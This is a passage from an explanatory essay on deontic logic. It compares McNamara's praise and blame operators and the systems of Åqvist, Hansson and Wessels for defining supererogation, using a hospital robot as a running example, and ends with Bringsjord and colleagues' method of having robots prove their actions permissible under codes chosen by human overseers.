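For any *p*, praise can attach to *p*, to ¬*p* or to neither, and so can blame, which gives nine combinations. Two are impossible because they make the same thing both praiseworthy and blameworthy, which leaves seven. The reduced version of Chisholm's scheme also has seven classes, but they include the obligatory and the forbidden. McNamara keeps duty separate, so each of his seven combinations can occur with *p* obligatory, optional or prohibited, making 21 classes.

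The traditional notions are all among the seven optional ones. What McNamara calls the classical analysis counts an act as supererogatory if it is optional, praiseworthy to do and not blameworthy to omit:

OP *p* & PW *p* & ¬BW ¬*p*.

Its mirror image is the suberogatory act, Chisholm's "offence", which is optional, blameworthy to do and not praiseworthy to omit:

OP *p* & BW *p* & ¬PW ¬*p*.

The philosopher Gregory Mellema calls the first of these the standard account. He added two notions for optional acts where one choice is praiseworthy and the other blameworthy.

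| Optional act | Doing it | Omitting it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supererogatory | Praiseworthy | Neutral | Rescuing a child from a fire |
| Quasi-supererogatory | Praiseworthy | Blameworthy | Returning a favour at some inconvenience |
| Suberogatory | Blameworthy | Neutral | Not saying "hello" back to a colleague in the hall |
| Quasi-suberogatory | Blameworthy | Praiseworthy | Declining to return that favour |
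| Fully indifferent | Neutral | Neutral | Wearing black socks |

Of the two remaining classes, one contains omissions of supererogatory acts, such as leaving the child's rescue to the fire brigade, and the other contains omissions of suberogatory acts, such as saying "hello" back. McNamara writes that anything optional but not fully indifferent falls under one of the other four notions. Strictly, either it or its negation does, since leaving the rescue to the fire brigade falls under none of the four.

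### Meinong, Schwartz and the laws of omission

The same language can express Meinong's ranking of acts by class, which Schwartz also endorsed in 1934. McNamara treats this ranking as ordering acts by how well they reflect on the agent, with neutral acts between obligatory ones and offences.

The ranking is not a theorem, since an obligatory act ranks above a supererogatory one in some models. McNamara adds an explanation to Chisholm's objection about lending a book. Whether an act is a duty depends on the act and its alternatives, while how much praise the agent deserves depends partly on her motives and on how hard the act was. A soldier who holds her post against a sudden attack may be doing only her duty, but she deserves more praise than someone who does a small favour.

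Meinong's laws of omission fail here, as they did in Chisholm's scheme. Omitting a supererogatory act is not an offence, because by definition the omission is not blameworthy. The law also fails in the other direction, since returning a "hello" is not supererogatory even though failing to return it may be an offence.

The laws hold for Mellema's two additions. A quasi-supererogatory act is praiseworthy to do and blameworthy to omit, so omitting it is quasi-suberogatory, and the reverse is also true. If Meinong thought that stepping aside for a business competitor deserved praise and that failing to do so deserved some blame, he was describing what Mellema later called quasi-supererogation.

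### Links the logic leaves open

So far nothing connects praise and blame with duty. Many people would add at least two connections:

- Whatever is praiseworthy is permissible (PW *p* → PE *p*).
- Whatever is blameworthy is not obligatory (BW *p* → PE ¬*p*).

McNamara doubts both, and gives counterexamples in which the agent doesn't know a relevant fact. In one, a single parent gives a large sum to a charity for stray cats, not knowing that a stock market crash has just wiped out his savings. His children now need every penny, so the gift is impermissible, but he is praiseworthy for it because he meant well and could not have known. In the other, the same parent callously refuses $20 to a good friend who has helped him before. He is blameworthy for refusing, even though he is obligated, without knowing it, to keep the money for his children.

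One could reply that people's duties depend on what they can know, so the gift was permissible when he made it. McNamara answers that a friend who had heard about the crash could truly say "you can't do that!" before the parent knew about it. This is some evidence for duties that don't depend on knowledge, though it hardly settles the matter.

Because the logic has none of these links built in, anyone can add one as an axiom and see what disappears.

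| Added principle | Effect |
|---|---|
| PW *p* → PE *p* and BW *p* → PE ¬*p* | Six of the 21 classes disappear, all of them obligatory or prohibited |
| PW *p* → OB *p* | No act is supererogatory, quasi-supererogatory or quasi-suberogatory |
| BW *p* → IM *p* | No act is suberogatory, quasi-suberogatory or quasi-supererogatory |
| PW *p* → OB *p* and BW *p* → IM *p* | Nine classes remain, and everything optional is fully indifferent |
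| Both of these and their converses | Three classes remain |

This is useful because arguments about supererogation often depend on an unstated link. Pybus's case against supererogation, for example, is roughly the second row. Someone who accepts that row has to explain what the rescuer's duty is when she could save Tim or Tara but not both, since saving either would be praiseworthy and she would therefore have two incompatible duties.

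The third row is more popular, and McNamara suspects that it explains why even firm believers in supererogation reject suberogation. If whatever is blameworthy is prohibited, no act can be both blameworthy and permitted. Another common argument against suberogation is that once we permit some blameworthy acts, nothing stops us from permitting utterly reprehensible ones. McNamara replies that the callous refusal shows that a very blameworthy act can be permitted, and even obligatory.

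This reply refutes the principle as it stands, but an opponent of suberogation can still claim that whatever is blameworthy *when the agent knows the facts* is prohibited. The parent is not a counterexample to this narrower principle, because the parent didn't know about the crash. The principle does apply to a diner who lingers while others wait, since the diner knows everything relevant.

The philosopher Julia Driver's discussion of owed favours gives a better reason for leaving the link out. People say "thanks, I owe you one" even when the favour was done without conditions. If the return favour is owed, it sounds like a duty, but then it isn't a favour. Without the third row, we can say that returning the favour is optional but refusing to return it is blameworthy. McNamara notes that DWE can solve the problem without the concept of blame, by saying that one ought to return the favour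 but doesn't have to.

The converse links, from duty to praise and from wrongdoing to blame, also do not always hold. Not murdering the neighbours' children is obligatory but earns no praise, least of all when someone refrains only out of fear. People sometimes do wrong without being to blame because they did not realise that a general prohibition covered their case.

### The minimum again

The classical definition has a fault unrelated to these links. McNamara imagines a soldier on guard who may choose between two positions, one better for the camp and the other a little safer for her. Taking the safer one is the minimum she may do. During a massive attack she holds it, at the risk of almost certain death.

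Holding the second position is optional, because she could have held the first, and it is clearly praiseworthy. *Not* holding it cannot be blameworthy, because then she would be to blame even if she had chosen the first position for the best of reasons. So the definition makes her act supererogatory, although it is the least she could do. Chisholm's definition has the same flaw, since it makes a gift of exactly the required $25 supererogatory.

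We might try to exclude whatever the minimum involves by adding ¬MI *p*. But suppose there are two equally good fallback positions, side by side. The minimum then involves neither in particular, since she could hold the other one, so holding either would still count as supererogatory. In *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, McNamara therefore requires that the minimum *exclude* the act (MI ¬*p*). This is the condition that DWE uses for acts beyond the call, and the revised definitions are:

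- Supererogatory: SU *p* means BC *p* & PW *p* & ¬BW ¬*p*.
- Suberogatory: OF *p* means PS *p* & BW *p* & ¬PW ¬*p*.

A permissible act can be suboptimal without being suberogatory. A mailwoman who saves Tim, when she could have saved twins at even greater risk to herself, has done less than the best, but nobody would blame her.

Supererogatory acts exceed the minimum, while suberogatory acts fall short of the maximum. The prefixes "super" and "sub" misleadingly suggest a single line between them, but suberogatory acts are permissible, so they can't fall below the minimum. An act between the minimum and the maximum, like saving only Tim, meets both conditions, so we need praise or blame to decide whether to call it supererogatory or suberogatory.

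McNamara left the full combination of the two systems for later work, so no axioms connect PW and BW with MI and MA. We can still apply the definitions by giving one model both rankings.

### The ward robot under praise and blame

The ward needs a ranking of propositions as well as one of outcomes. Suppose, for now, that the robot is a fit object of praise and blame, and that:

- Staying all night is praiseworthy, and not staying is neutral.
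- Answering the greeting is neutral, as a plain courtesy, and ignoring it is blameworthy.
- Delivering the medicine is neutral, because it is the robot's routine work, and not delivering it is blameworthy.
- Neither corridor earns praise or blame, and nor does answering and then leaving.

| Sentence | Status in DWE | Status with praise and blame |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the medicine (*d*) | Obligatory | Obligatory, and blameworthy to omit |
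| It stays all night (*s*) | Beyond the call | Supererogatory |
| It answers the greeting (*g*) | Beyond the call | Neither supererogatory nor suberogatory |
| It ignores the greeting (¬*g*) | Permissibly suboptimal | Suberogatory |
| It does not stay all night (¬*s*) | Permissibly suboptimal | Neither |
| It answers and then leaves (*g* & ¬*s*) | Beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal | Neither |
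| It takes the left corridor (*l*) | Indifferent | Indifferent |

The new operators distinguish answering the greeting from staying all night, because only staying is praiseworthy. They also distinguish ignoring the greeting from not staying, because only ignoring it is blameworthy. The tautology serves as the dividing line between good and bad, which DWE lacks.

These verdicts depend on the assumptions. If answering deserves praise, it is supererogatory when silence deserves no blame and quasi-supererogatory when silence deserves blame. Anyone who holds that whatever is blameworthy is prohibited must reject the table and say either that the robot has a duty to answer or that it is not to blame for staying silent.

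The logic also implies almost nothing about compound acts. Staying all night is praiseworthy, but a model could still make staying all night *after taking the left corridor* blameworthy. Whoever builds the model has to settle such cases one by one.

### A robot that nobody can praise or blame

Perhaps no robot deserves praise or blame, because it is not conscious or has no motives of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the worry that if causal laws determine every event, including human actions, it is hard to see how people control what they do. Someone who still praises people despite this worry can't exempt robots just because their programs determine what they do.

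If nothing the robot does reflects on it in any way, the framework can represent this by ranking every proposition level with the tautology. PW, BW, SU and OF are then never true, and only three of the 21 classes have members: the obligatory, the prohibited and the optional, as in SDL. Staying all night becomes "fully indifferent" in McNamara's sense, which means only that it is optional and does not reflect on the robot. It is still beyond the call by the ranking of outcomes.

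The alternative is to read the operators as evaluating acts. PW *p* would mean that *p* is a good thing to do, and BW *p* that it is a bad thing to do, much like Chisholm's GD and BD. This would change the operators' meaning, since McNamara holds that calling an act praiseworthy is only a derivative way of calling its agent praiseworthy for doing it. It would also make the villain's rescue of the infant supererogatory, if rescuing a child is a good thing to do and leaving the rescue to others is not a bad one.

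For a robot without motives, though, that objection is much weaker, because what the robot does is the only reason it could deserve credit. All the verdicts in the ward table still hold on the new reading if staying is good and ignoring the greeting is bad. The two links that McNamara doubted also become more attractive. He finds it plausible that whatever is good to do is permissible and whatever is bad to do is not obligatory. He suggests that people accept the versions with praise and blame because they confuse them with these two claims.

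A robot deciding what to do may not need either reading. McNamara points out that people who are deliberating or advising someone else normally ask what is permissible, what the least they can do is and what would be best, not how much credit they would get. OB, PE, MI and MA cover those questions. Praise and blame matter more to somebody judging the night's work afterwards, and the person they judge might be the engineer who programmed the robot to stay. McNamara's framework allows this, because people can deserve praise for the results of their actions. But its operators are relative to an agent, so we would have to ask what the *engineer* was obligated to do, and whether a robot that stays all night is more than the hospital could demand of her.

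## Three alternatives: Åqvist, Hansson and Wessels

Praise and blame add information about the agent to DWE's ranking of outcomes. Three other proposals change how the ranking itself enters the definition of supererogation. Lennart Åqvist gives every level of goodness a name in the language of the logic. Sven Ove Hansson compares an act with other ways of fulfilling one particular duty. Ulla Wessels weighs an act's moral gain against its cost to the agent. (A ranking is not the only possible starting point. Aleks Knoks and David Streit approach supererogation through reasons, in the volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues.)

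### Åqvist: a name for every level

Åqvist saw an early version of DWE and published his own system in 1999, in "Supererogation and Offence in Deontic Logic". McNamara explains that its models sort all worlds into a fixed, finite number of levels, *m*. The first level holds the best worlds, and the last holds all the unacceptable ones, however much they differ from one another. Åqvist uses the same ranking for every world, whereas DWE lets the ranking vary from world to world.

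The language has a frame constant for each level, a sentence that is true in exactly the worlds on that level. The ward has four levels, so *m* is 4. Q₁ is true at level 3, where the robot stays all night, Q₂ at level 2, Q₃ at level 1, and Q₄ at level 0, where it does not deliver.

The other new symbols are □ and ◇. □*p* means that *p* is true in every world of the model, and ◇*p* that it is true in at least one. The axioms are the tautologies, the usual laws for this kind of necessity (the modal logic S5), and three principles about levels:

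- Qᵢ → ¬Qⱼ, when *i* and *j* are different. No world is on two levels.
- Q₁ ∨ Q₂ ∨ … ∨ Qₘ. Every world is on one of the *m* levels.
- ◇Q₁ & ◇Q₂ & … & ◇Qₘ. No level is empty.

Åqvist states that the logic for each *m* is sound and complete. Its deontic operators need no axioms of their own because they are abbreviations. With four levels there are three of them:

- MUST₁ *p* means □((Q₁ ∨ Q₂ ∨ Q₃) → *p*). All acceptable worlds make *p* true, so this is OB *p*.
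- MUST₂ *p* means □((Q₁ ∨ Q₂) → *p*). All acceptable worlds above the lowest level make *p* true.
- MUST₃ *p* means □(Q₁ → *p*). All the best worlds make *p* true, so this is MA *p*.

Each operator implies the next, and each obeys the laws of SDL. D holds for MUST₃, for example, because if MUST₃ *p* and MUST₃ ¬*p* were both true, Q₁ would be false at every world, but the third principle requires a world where Q₁ is true. In *Three characterizability problems in deontic logic* (2000), Åqvist writes the same operators as O₁, O₂ and so on.

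To define supererogation, Åqvist follows Chisholm's phrase "non-obligatory well-doing". An act is supererogatory if it is good and not something one must do, and it is an offence if it is permissible and its omission is good. The question is which operator means "good". In a case with three acceptable levels, a passer-by has to rescue at least one of three trapped infants, may rescue two, and does best by rescuing all three. Åqvist reads MUST₁ as "must", MUST₂ as "ought" and MUST₃ as "good". The same readings give these results on the ward:

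| Sentence | Status in DWE | Status on Åqvist's readings |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the medicine (*d*) | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| It stays all night (*s*) | Beyond the call | Supererogatory |
| It answers the greeting (*g*) | Beyond the call | Supererogatory |
| It ignores the greeting (¬*g*) | Permissibly suboptimal | Offence |
| It does not stay all night (¬*s*) | Permissibly suboptimal | Offence |
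| It answers and then leaves (*g* & ¬*s*) | Beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal | Offence |
| It stays, having taken the left corridor (*s* & *l*) | Beyond the call | Neither |

The offences are hard to accept. A robot that delivers the medicine, answers politely and leaves counts as having done something bad, only because it could have done something heroic. In Åqvist's case, a passer-by who braves the fire to rescue two of the infants commits an offence by not rescuing the third. This follows from the definitions, because "*p* is supererogatory" and "¬*p* is an offence" abbreviate equivalent formulas. Meinong's law of omission therefore holds, although Åqvist was trying to capture the notions of Chisholm, who had rejected it.

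McNamara also objects to Åqvist's reading of "good". A firefighter may have to choose between a dangerous rescue and a faster but even more dangerous one. The less dangerous rescue is the minimum, but surely it is a good thing to do. On Åqvist's reading it cannot be good, since it never happens at the best level.

The definition of supererogation has two further faults, because it depends on what is true in *all* the best worlds. It does not count staying all night after taking the left corridor as supererogatory, since the robot takes the right corridor in one of the two best outcomes. It also wrongly counts "the robot stays all night or takes the left corridor" as supererogatory, although a robot can make this true by delivering through the left corridor and ignoring the patient. Like Chisholm's scheme, the definition does not require a supererogatory act to be incompatible with doing the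 minimum.

None of this is the fault of the frame constants. The same language can express the definition of "beyond the call" directly:

◇((Q₁ ∨ Q₂ ∨ Q₃) & *p*) & □(Q₃ → ¬*p*).

In words, *p* is true in some acceptable world and false in every world at the lowest acceptable level. With this definition and a matching one for "permissibly suboptimal", the logic agrees with DWE on every row of the table. McNamara allows that some of the problems may come from how Åqvist applied his framework.

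Reading MUST₂ as "ought" may even be an advantage. On the ward, MUST₂ *g* is true and MUST₂ *s* is false, so the robot ought to answer the greeting, but it is not true that it ought to stay all night. McNamara counts such results against Åqvist because he finds it plausible that one ought to do the best one can. Readers who were reluctant to accept DWE's conclusion that the robot ought to wear out its battery will prefer Åqvist's answer.

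A more basic objection is that Åqvist's models allow only finitely many levels of goodness. McNamara imagines a dial that gives someone pleasure. If it turns smoothly, there are infinitely many levels. One could add infinitely many constants, but nobody could learn them all as separate words. A defender can reply that people understand infinitely many numerals without learning them one at a time, and that Q₇ just means "the seventh-best level obtains". This reply works as long as one can count down from the best level, but it fails for the smooth dial, which has no second-best setting.

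Even with finitely many levels, Åqvist has a series of logics, one for each *m*. With only two acceptable levels, one can prove that nothing is both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal. With three, the ward is a counterexample. One must therefore know the number of levels to know which inferences are valid, whereas DWE has the same theorems however many levels there are. This may be only a minor drawback for a robot with a fixed list of possible outcomes.

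### Hansson: a better way of fulfilling a duty

Hansson wanted a weaker logic of obligation than SDL. Much of the work in deontic logic had dealt with SDL's paradoxes, such as the "duty" to deliver the medicine or stay all night. In *Preference-based deontic logic*, Hansson (1990) blamed this largely on the lack of a credible semantics for any weaker logic, and set out to provide one.

Hansson's approach ranks propositions instead of worlds. Here *p* ≥ *q* means that *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *p* > *q* means that *p* is better than *q*. In the version McNamara presents, the ranking is transitive, and "*p* or *q*" is either exactly as good as one of the two or between them. Hansson then classifies operators by how they behave when one moves up or down the ranking.

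"Good" carries upward, since anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good. Hansson holds that permission carries upward too: if PE *p* and *q* ≥ *p*, then PE *q*. Given the usual link between permission and obligation, this fixes how obligation behaves:

(OB *p* & ¬*p* ≥ ¬*q*) → OB *q*.

In words, if *p* is obligatory and omitting *q* is at least as bad as omitting *p*, then *q* is obligatory. This is because if *q* were not obligatory, omitting it would be permissible. Omitting *p* is at least as good as omitting *q*, so it would be permissible too, which contradicts the assumption that *p* is obligatory.

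Acts can be supererogatory only if an obligation to do one act does not imply an obligation to do every act that is at least as good. Delivering the medicine and staying all night is at least as good as delivering it. If the implication held, the duty to deliver the medicine would create a duty to stay all night as well.

The principle above has difficulty with small duties and great deeds. Suppose I have to return a friend's book, and could also rescue a child from a fire, which is beyond my duty. If failing to return the book were at least as good as failing to rescue the child, the principle would make the rescue obligatory. So Hansson has to rank failing to return a book below leaving a child in a fire. McNamara credits him with suggesting the reply that only the failure to return the book is blameworthy, and that anything blameworthy should rank below anything that is not. That saves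 the principle, but the ranking then no longer measures goodness alone and already includes much of what it was supposed to explain.

Hansson turned to supererogation itself in "Representing Supererogation" (2013). His starting point there resembles the ward's two corridors. I have to visit Ms. X and apologise. Doing so is good, and so is doing so while entering her apartment with my left foot first. Entering left foot first is not obligatory, but it is hardly supererogatory. Hansson concludes that a supererogatory act has to be a *better variant* of an obligatory one. In symbols, *p* is supererogatory relative to *q* when

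□(*p* → *q*) & OB *q* & OP *p* & (*p* > (*q* & ¬*p*)).

An act *p* is a *supererogatory* variant of a duty *q* if doing *p* necessarily fulfils *q*, *p* is itself optional, and fulfilling *q* by doing *p* is better than fulfilling it without doing *p*. If the first two conditions hold but fulfilling *q* by doing *p* is worse, *p* is a *substandard* variant of *q*.

On the ward, the robot's duty is to deliver the medicine, and it answers the greeting or stays all night only if it also delivers. Staying all night is better than delivering without staying, so it is supererogatory relative to delivery. Answering the greeting is also supererogatory, while delivering in silence is substandard. Delivering by the left corridor is neither supererogatory nor substandard, since it is exactly as good as delivering by the right one.

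The case of answering and then leaving (*g* & ¬*s*) is less clear. Hansson's definition compares this level 2 act with "the robot delivers, and either ignores the greeting or stays all night". That alternative mixes level 1 with level 3, and his conditions only place it somewhere between the two, so it could be better or worse than level 2.

McNamara notes that the definition makes sense only if a duty has the same value as the least good permissible way of fulfilling it. We can build a ranking on that idea by placing each permissible proposition at the lowest acceptable level where it is true, and all prohibited propositions together at the bottom. This ranking satisfies Hansson's conditions, and any proposition ranked at least as high as a permissible one is also permissible. The mixed alternative ranks at level 1, so answering and leaving is supererogatory and not substandard, whereas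 in DWE it is both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal.

On this ranking, Hansson's definition gives the same results as "beyond the call" for every act *p* that includes delivering the medicine. Every acceptable outcome at level 1 belongs either to *p* or to "delivers without *p*". So *p* can rank higher than "delivers without *p*" only if *p* is false throughout level 1, which is DWE's condition that the minimum exclude *p*.

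The two systems differ on acts that don't include a delivery. In DWE, "the robot stays all night or fails to deliver" is beyond the call, an instance of the Disjunctive Supererogation Problem. Hansson's definition excludes it, because the robot can make it true without fulfilling the duty to deliver. But if tautologies are obligatory, as in SDL, every act fulfils a duty, and on the ranking just described Hansson's definition no longer excludes the disjunction.

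One of two objections Hansson considers is that people call acts supererogatory without adding "relative to this duty". In his example, someone has promised to give a special book to either his aunt or his impoverished uncle, and also owes his aunt a birthday present. He gives her the book, although his uncle would have enjoyed it much more. The gift goes beyond his duty to give her a birthday present, but it is a substandard way of keeping his promise. Hansson tentatively suggests that an act is supererogatory without qualification if it is a supererogatory variant of at least one duty and a substandard variant of none, a test that the gift to the aunt fails.

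McNamara doubts that even the first half of this verdict follows from the definition. If the aunt gets some other present, the uncle can have the book, and that might well be better overall. The gift looks supererogatory only if we ignore the uncle, but Hansson's ranking takes everything into account. Hansson would need a separate ranking for each duty to get the result he wants.

The more serious objection is that some supererogatory acts do not fulfil any duty. Hansson's example is stopping to calm a stranger in distress. He replies that this fulfils a general duty to be kind. But it isn't clear that one kind act is enough to fulfil such a duty, and a duty to be kind at every opportunity would be very demanding.

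Suppose the robot on the ward has no medicine to deliver and is on its way to recharge when it passes a frightened patient. In DWE, staying is beyond the call if moving on is acceptable and staying is better. But on Hansson's account, staying is supererogatory only if we can find a duty that it fulfils.

Hansson concedes that a duty is particularly hard to find when someone risks her life for another person and has no less dangerous way to help. He calls such cases unusual and regards the use of "supererogation" for them as derivative. But they are very close to Urmson's original examples, so a definition that leaves them out covers at best one kind of supererogation. McNamara accepts it as a definition of one kind and offers his own version, in which the agent has a duty to bring *q* about, and it is beyond the call for her to do so *by* bringing *p* about.

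### Wessels: when better is not good enough

Wessels argues that Hansson's principle that permission carries upward is false. In *Beyond the Call of Duty* (2015), she argues against what she calls the threshold model, on which morality requires a certain amount of good and anything that does more good is supererogatory.

She asks us to imagine someone who can give one of five sums to save lives. The numbers are invented, and readers can change them as long as the pattern stays the same.

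| Donation | Lives saved | Wessels's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | Impermissible |
| €50 | 1 | The required minimum |
| €5,000 | 100 | Supererogatory |
| €10,000 | 101 | Impermissible |
| €10,050 | 200 | Supererogatory |

The gift of €10,000 is the surprising row. It saves more lives than the gift of €5,000, but another €50, which would make little difference to the donor, would save 99 more. Nobody has to give €10,000, but someone who is going to give that much must add the €50. Wessels calls such a case a supererogation hole, because supererogatory acts surround an impermissible one.

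McNamara reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. If the donor gives at least €10,000, she has a duty to give at least €10,050.
2. So she has a duty not to give at least €10,000 without giving at least €10,050.
3. Giving exactly €10,000 would be doing just that.
4. So she has a duty not to give exactly €10,000.

The last step relies on the rule that whatever follows from an obligation is obligatory. SDL and DWE both have this rule, but Hansson wanted to avoid the paradoxes it produces. Someone who rejects the rule in general could still accept the step in this case.

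One might object that this puts a donor who saves 101 people in the same class as one who saves nobody. Wessels answers that impermissible acts vary widely in seriousness, from pinching one's brother for no reason to killing a hundred people.

A harder objection is that these conditional duties could accumulate. Suppose that every further €50 beyond €10,050 saves another hundred lives. At each point the donor could do much more good for a trifling sum, so she might have to keep giving until she reached €50,000. Supererogation was supposed to protect people from such demands. Wessels considers a fixed limit on sacrifice but rejects it, because one can always imagine a disaster so large that preventing it would justify one more moment of pain. She instead proposes a "bulk discount": the more the donor has already given, the less she is required to add for the same moral gain. She might owe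 another €50 after giving €10,000, but only another €25 after giving €11,000. Wessels admits that the duties may still add up beyond any limit, only more slowly, so her proposal will not satisfy people who want firm protection from morality's demands.

Her own proposal, the Format, is based on how good each action is morally and how good it is for the agent. For any two actions *i* and *j*, a function SM combines these four values into a number, the "supererogation measure" of *j* relative to *i*. The number goes up as the agent's sacrifice in choosing *j* over *i* grows, and down as the moral gain grows. A larger moral gain makes an act less supererogatory because a given sacrifice is more likely to be a duty when a great deal is at stake.

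If the number is above a threshold *z*, then *j* is supererogatory relative to *i*. It must be below *z* if *j* is morally worse than *i* or costs the agent nothing extra. (In McNamara's formal statement of the Format, two of the function's arguments are the wrong way round.)

An action *j* is then supererogatory in a situation when both of these conditions hold:

- There is an action *i* such that *j*, and every action morally better than *i*, is supererogatory relative to *i*.
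- Every action morally better than *j* is supererogatory relative to *j*.

The second condition excludes the gift of €10,000, because adding €50 is such a small sacrifice for such a large gain that giving €10,050 is not supererogatory relative to giving €10,000. The first condition applies the same test to *i*, because doing better than an impermissible action is no achievement.

Wessels leaves the function and the threshold open. To apply the Format to the ward, we can assume that moral value and cost to the robot are measured in points, and that one action is supererogatory relative to another if it is morally at least as good and its extra cost exceeds its extra moral value. To create a hole, we can add an outcome in which the robot stays most of the night but leaves just before the nurse arrives, so that the patient panics.

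| What the robot does | Moral value | Cost to the robot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not deliver (level 0) | 0 | 0 | Impermissible |
| It delivers and ignores the greeting (level 1) | 10 | 1 | Impermissible |
| It delivers and answers (level 2) | 12 | 1 | The required minimum |
| It delivers, answers, and leaves just before the nurse arrives | 14 | 20 | Impermissible |
| It delivers, answers, and stays until the nurse arrives (level 3) | 25 | 21 | Supererogatory |

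Staying until the nurse arrives costs 20 points more than answering and leaving at once, for a moral gain of 13, so it is supererogatory. Leaving just before she arrives also passes the comparison with level 2, since it costs 19 points more for a gain of 2. But staying until she arrives would add 11 points of moral value for only one more point of cost, so the robot may not leave just before. If its battery could not last until she came, the longer stay would be missing from the table and the shorter one would become supererogatory.

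The Format's result for level 1 is more surprising. Answering the greeting is better than ignoring it, and the robot loses nothing extra by answering, so the Format makes answering a duty. DWE takes it as given that level 1 is acceptable, so answering is beyond the call. The Format would agree with DWE only if the robot lost more than 2 points by answering. The Format therefore can't classify small, effortless favours as supererogatory, although the wide use of the word includes them.

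The systems can also disagree when an act brings no moral gain. Wessels describes a woman who enters a burning house to save a child, although the owner would have done so if she had not. Her act does not improve the outcome, but she has taken the risk on herself, so it can be supererogatory under the Format. If a DWE model ranks outcomes only by the good they contain, going in and staying out rank equally, so going in is not beyond the call.

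DWE can accommodate holes, because it does not assume that whatever is better than an acceptable world is acceptable. The modeller has to choose to leave the gift of €10,000 out of the acceptable worlds, whereas in the Format its exclusion follows from the numbers. With holes, the stronger operators that McNamara added to DWE can give different results. "Giving at least €5,000" satisfies the operator that requires every such gift to rank above the minimum, but not the one that also requires every such gift to be acceptable.

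Hansson could try to keep his principle by ranking the €10,000 gift below the €5,000 gift, arguing that the larger gift wastes the chance to save 99 people. But the larger gift saves one more life, and Wessels considers it indisputably better.

To apply the Format to a robot, we have to decide whether anything is a sacrifice for the robot itself, which DWE does not require. A worn-out battery costs the hospital money, but if nothing can be good or bad for the robot, none of its actions involves a sacrifice, and so none is supererogatory. Every action short of the morally best one is then impermissible, and the robot has a duty to stay all night.

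## Proving that a robot's actions are permissible

The logics discussed so far sort acts into classes, but a robot also needs a rule for using those classes when it acts. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed a strict rule, under which a robot may perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that the action is permissible. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006) describes the method in general terms and applies it to a hospital.

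### Proof before action

The method is meant to establish two things about a robot:

- It takes only permissible actions.
- It performs all the relevant actions that are obligatory for it, allowing for ties and conflicts between the available actions.

It has five steps:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code. They may mix theories, for example by treating doses of painkillers in a utilitarian way but not mercy killing.
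2. They translate the code into formulas of a deontic logic.
3. They add formulas for general truths, such as the order of moments in time, and for local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. They program the logic's axioms and rules into the robot, which searches for a proof that an action is permissible.
5. If the search gives no verdict, the robot stops and humans investigate, with the help of an interactive theorem prover.

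Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proofs to tests because a robot can pass every test and still fail the next time. They also want people to be able to follow the proofs, so they use natural deduction, in which one reasons from suppositions as mathematicians do. A proof can still lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false. For example, a robot with the wrong floor plan can prove false things about where it is going.

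A robot that must prove each action permissible before taking it may be unable to fulfil a duty without human help. Suppose the ward robot's code contains only OB *d*, the duty to deliver the medicine. In SDL, the robot can prove PE *d*, which means that delivery is permissible. But it has to take one of two corridors, and it cannot prove that taking the left one is permissible or that taking the right one is, because OB *d* is true in a model where only the left corridor is acceptable and also in one where only the right corridor is. The robot would have to stop and ask a human which way to go.

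Adding OP *l* to the code solves this. Bringsjord and colleagues expect a real code to classify every basic action a hospital robot can perform, so it would include such permissions, but somebody has to write them all. A more relaxed rule would let the robot do anything it cannot prove to be *forbidden*. That rule needs no list of permissions, but it also allows whatever the code's writers forgot to forbid.

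### Two robots in intensive care

SDL has no symbols for agents or actions. The hospital example therefore uses a logic that John Horty published in 2001 and Yuko Murakami later axiomatised. It has two operators for a robot *r*:

- Δᵣ *p*: *r* sees to it that *p*.
- ⊙ᵣ *p*: *r* ought to see to it that *p*.

Bringsjord and colleagues stress that ⊙ᵣ *p* does not mean "it ought to be that *r* sees to it that *p*", which was Chisholm's way of expressing a personal duty.

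In the example, robot R₁ looks after a patient who is on life support but is expected to recover. It could end the life support without human authorisation to provide organs for five other people. Robot R₂ looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very expensive drug, and it could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome (+!!) is that R₁ continues the life support and R₂ gives the drug without delay. Delaying the drug is bad (−), ending the life support is worse (−!), and doing both is worst (−!!).

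The overseers compare four codes by asking whether each one implies the best outcome.

| Code | What it requires | Outcomes it leaves open | Does it prove (+!!)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R₁ ends the life support | (−!) and (−!!) | No |
| O | R₂ does not delay the drug | (+!!) and (−!) | No |
| J* | R₁ ends the life support and R₂ delays the drug | (−!!) | No |
| O* | R₁ maintains the life support and R₂ does not delay the drug | (+!!) | Yes |

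Code O fails because it says nothing about R₁. Only O* settles what both robots do, so the overseers should install O*.

The proof also needs a premise that links duty to action:

⊙ᵣ⊙ᵣ *p* → Δᵣ *p*.

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that *p*, then it does see to it that *p*. Bringsjord and colleagues call such doubled obligations "stringent". The codes contain only single obligations, so the proof also assumes that those obligations are stringent.

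The example therefore proves less than the method is meant to prove. It assumes that the robots obey O* and shows only that they then bring about the best outcome. It also compares whole codes, whereas the method requires a proof about each action. Finally, the overseers rank the outcomes before the proof begins. Someone who thought five lives outweigh one would rank them differently, and the same reasoning could then support J.

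In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that ethical control of robots will be dangerously brittle unless it is built into the operating system.

### Broken duties, slow proofs and missing codes

Bringsjord and colleagues discuss three difficulties themselves. One is that robots will work with people who break their obligations, and SDL handles broken obligations badly. Their example is a version of a paradox that Chisholm published in 1963:

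1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery: OB *p*.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient that he will: OB(*p* → *q*).
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬*p* → OB ¬*q*.
4. He does not perform it: ¬*p*.

This could easily happen, but lines 1 and 2 give OB *q* by axiom K, while lines 3 and 4 give OB ¬*q*, and the two together contradict axiom D. Duties like the one in line 3, which arise when someone violates another duty, are called contrary-to-duty obligations.

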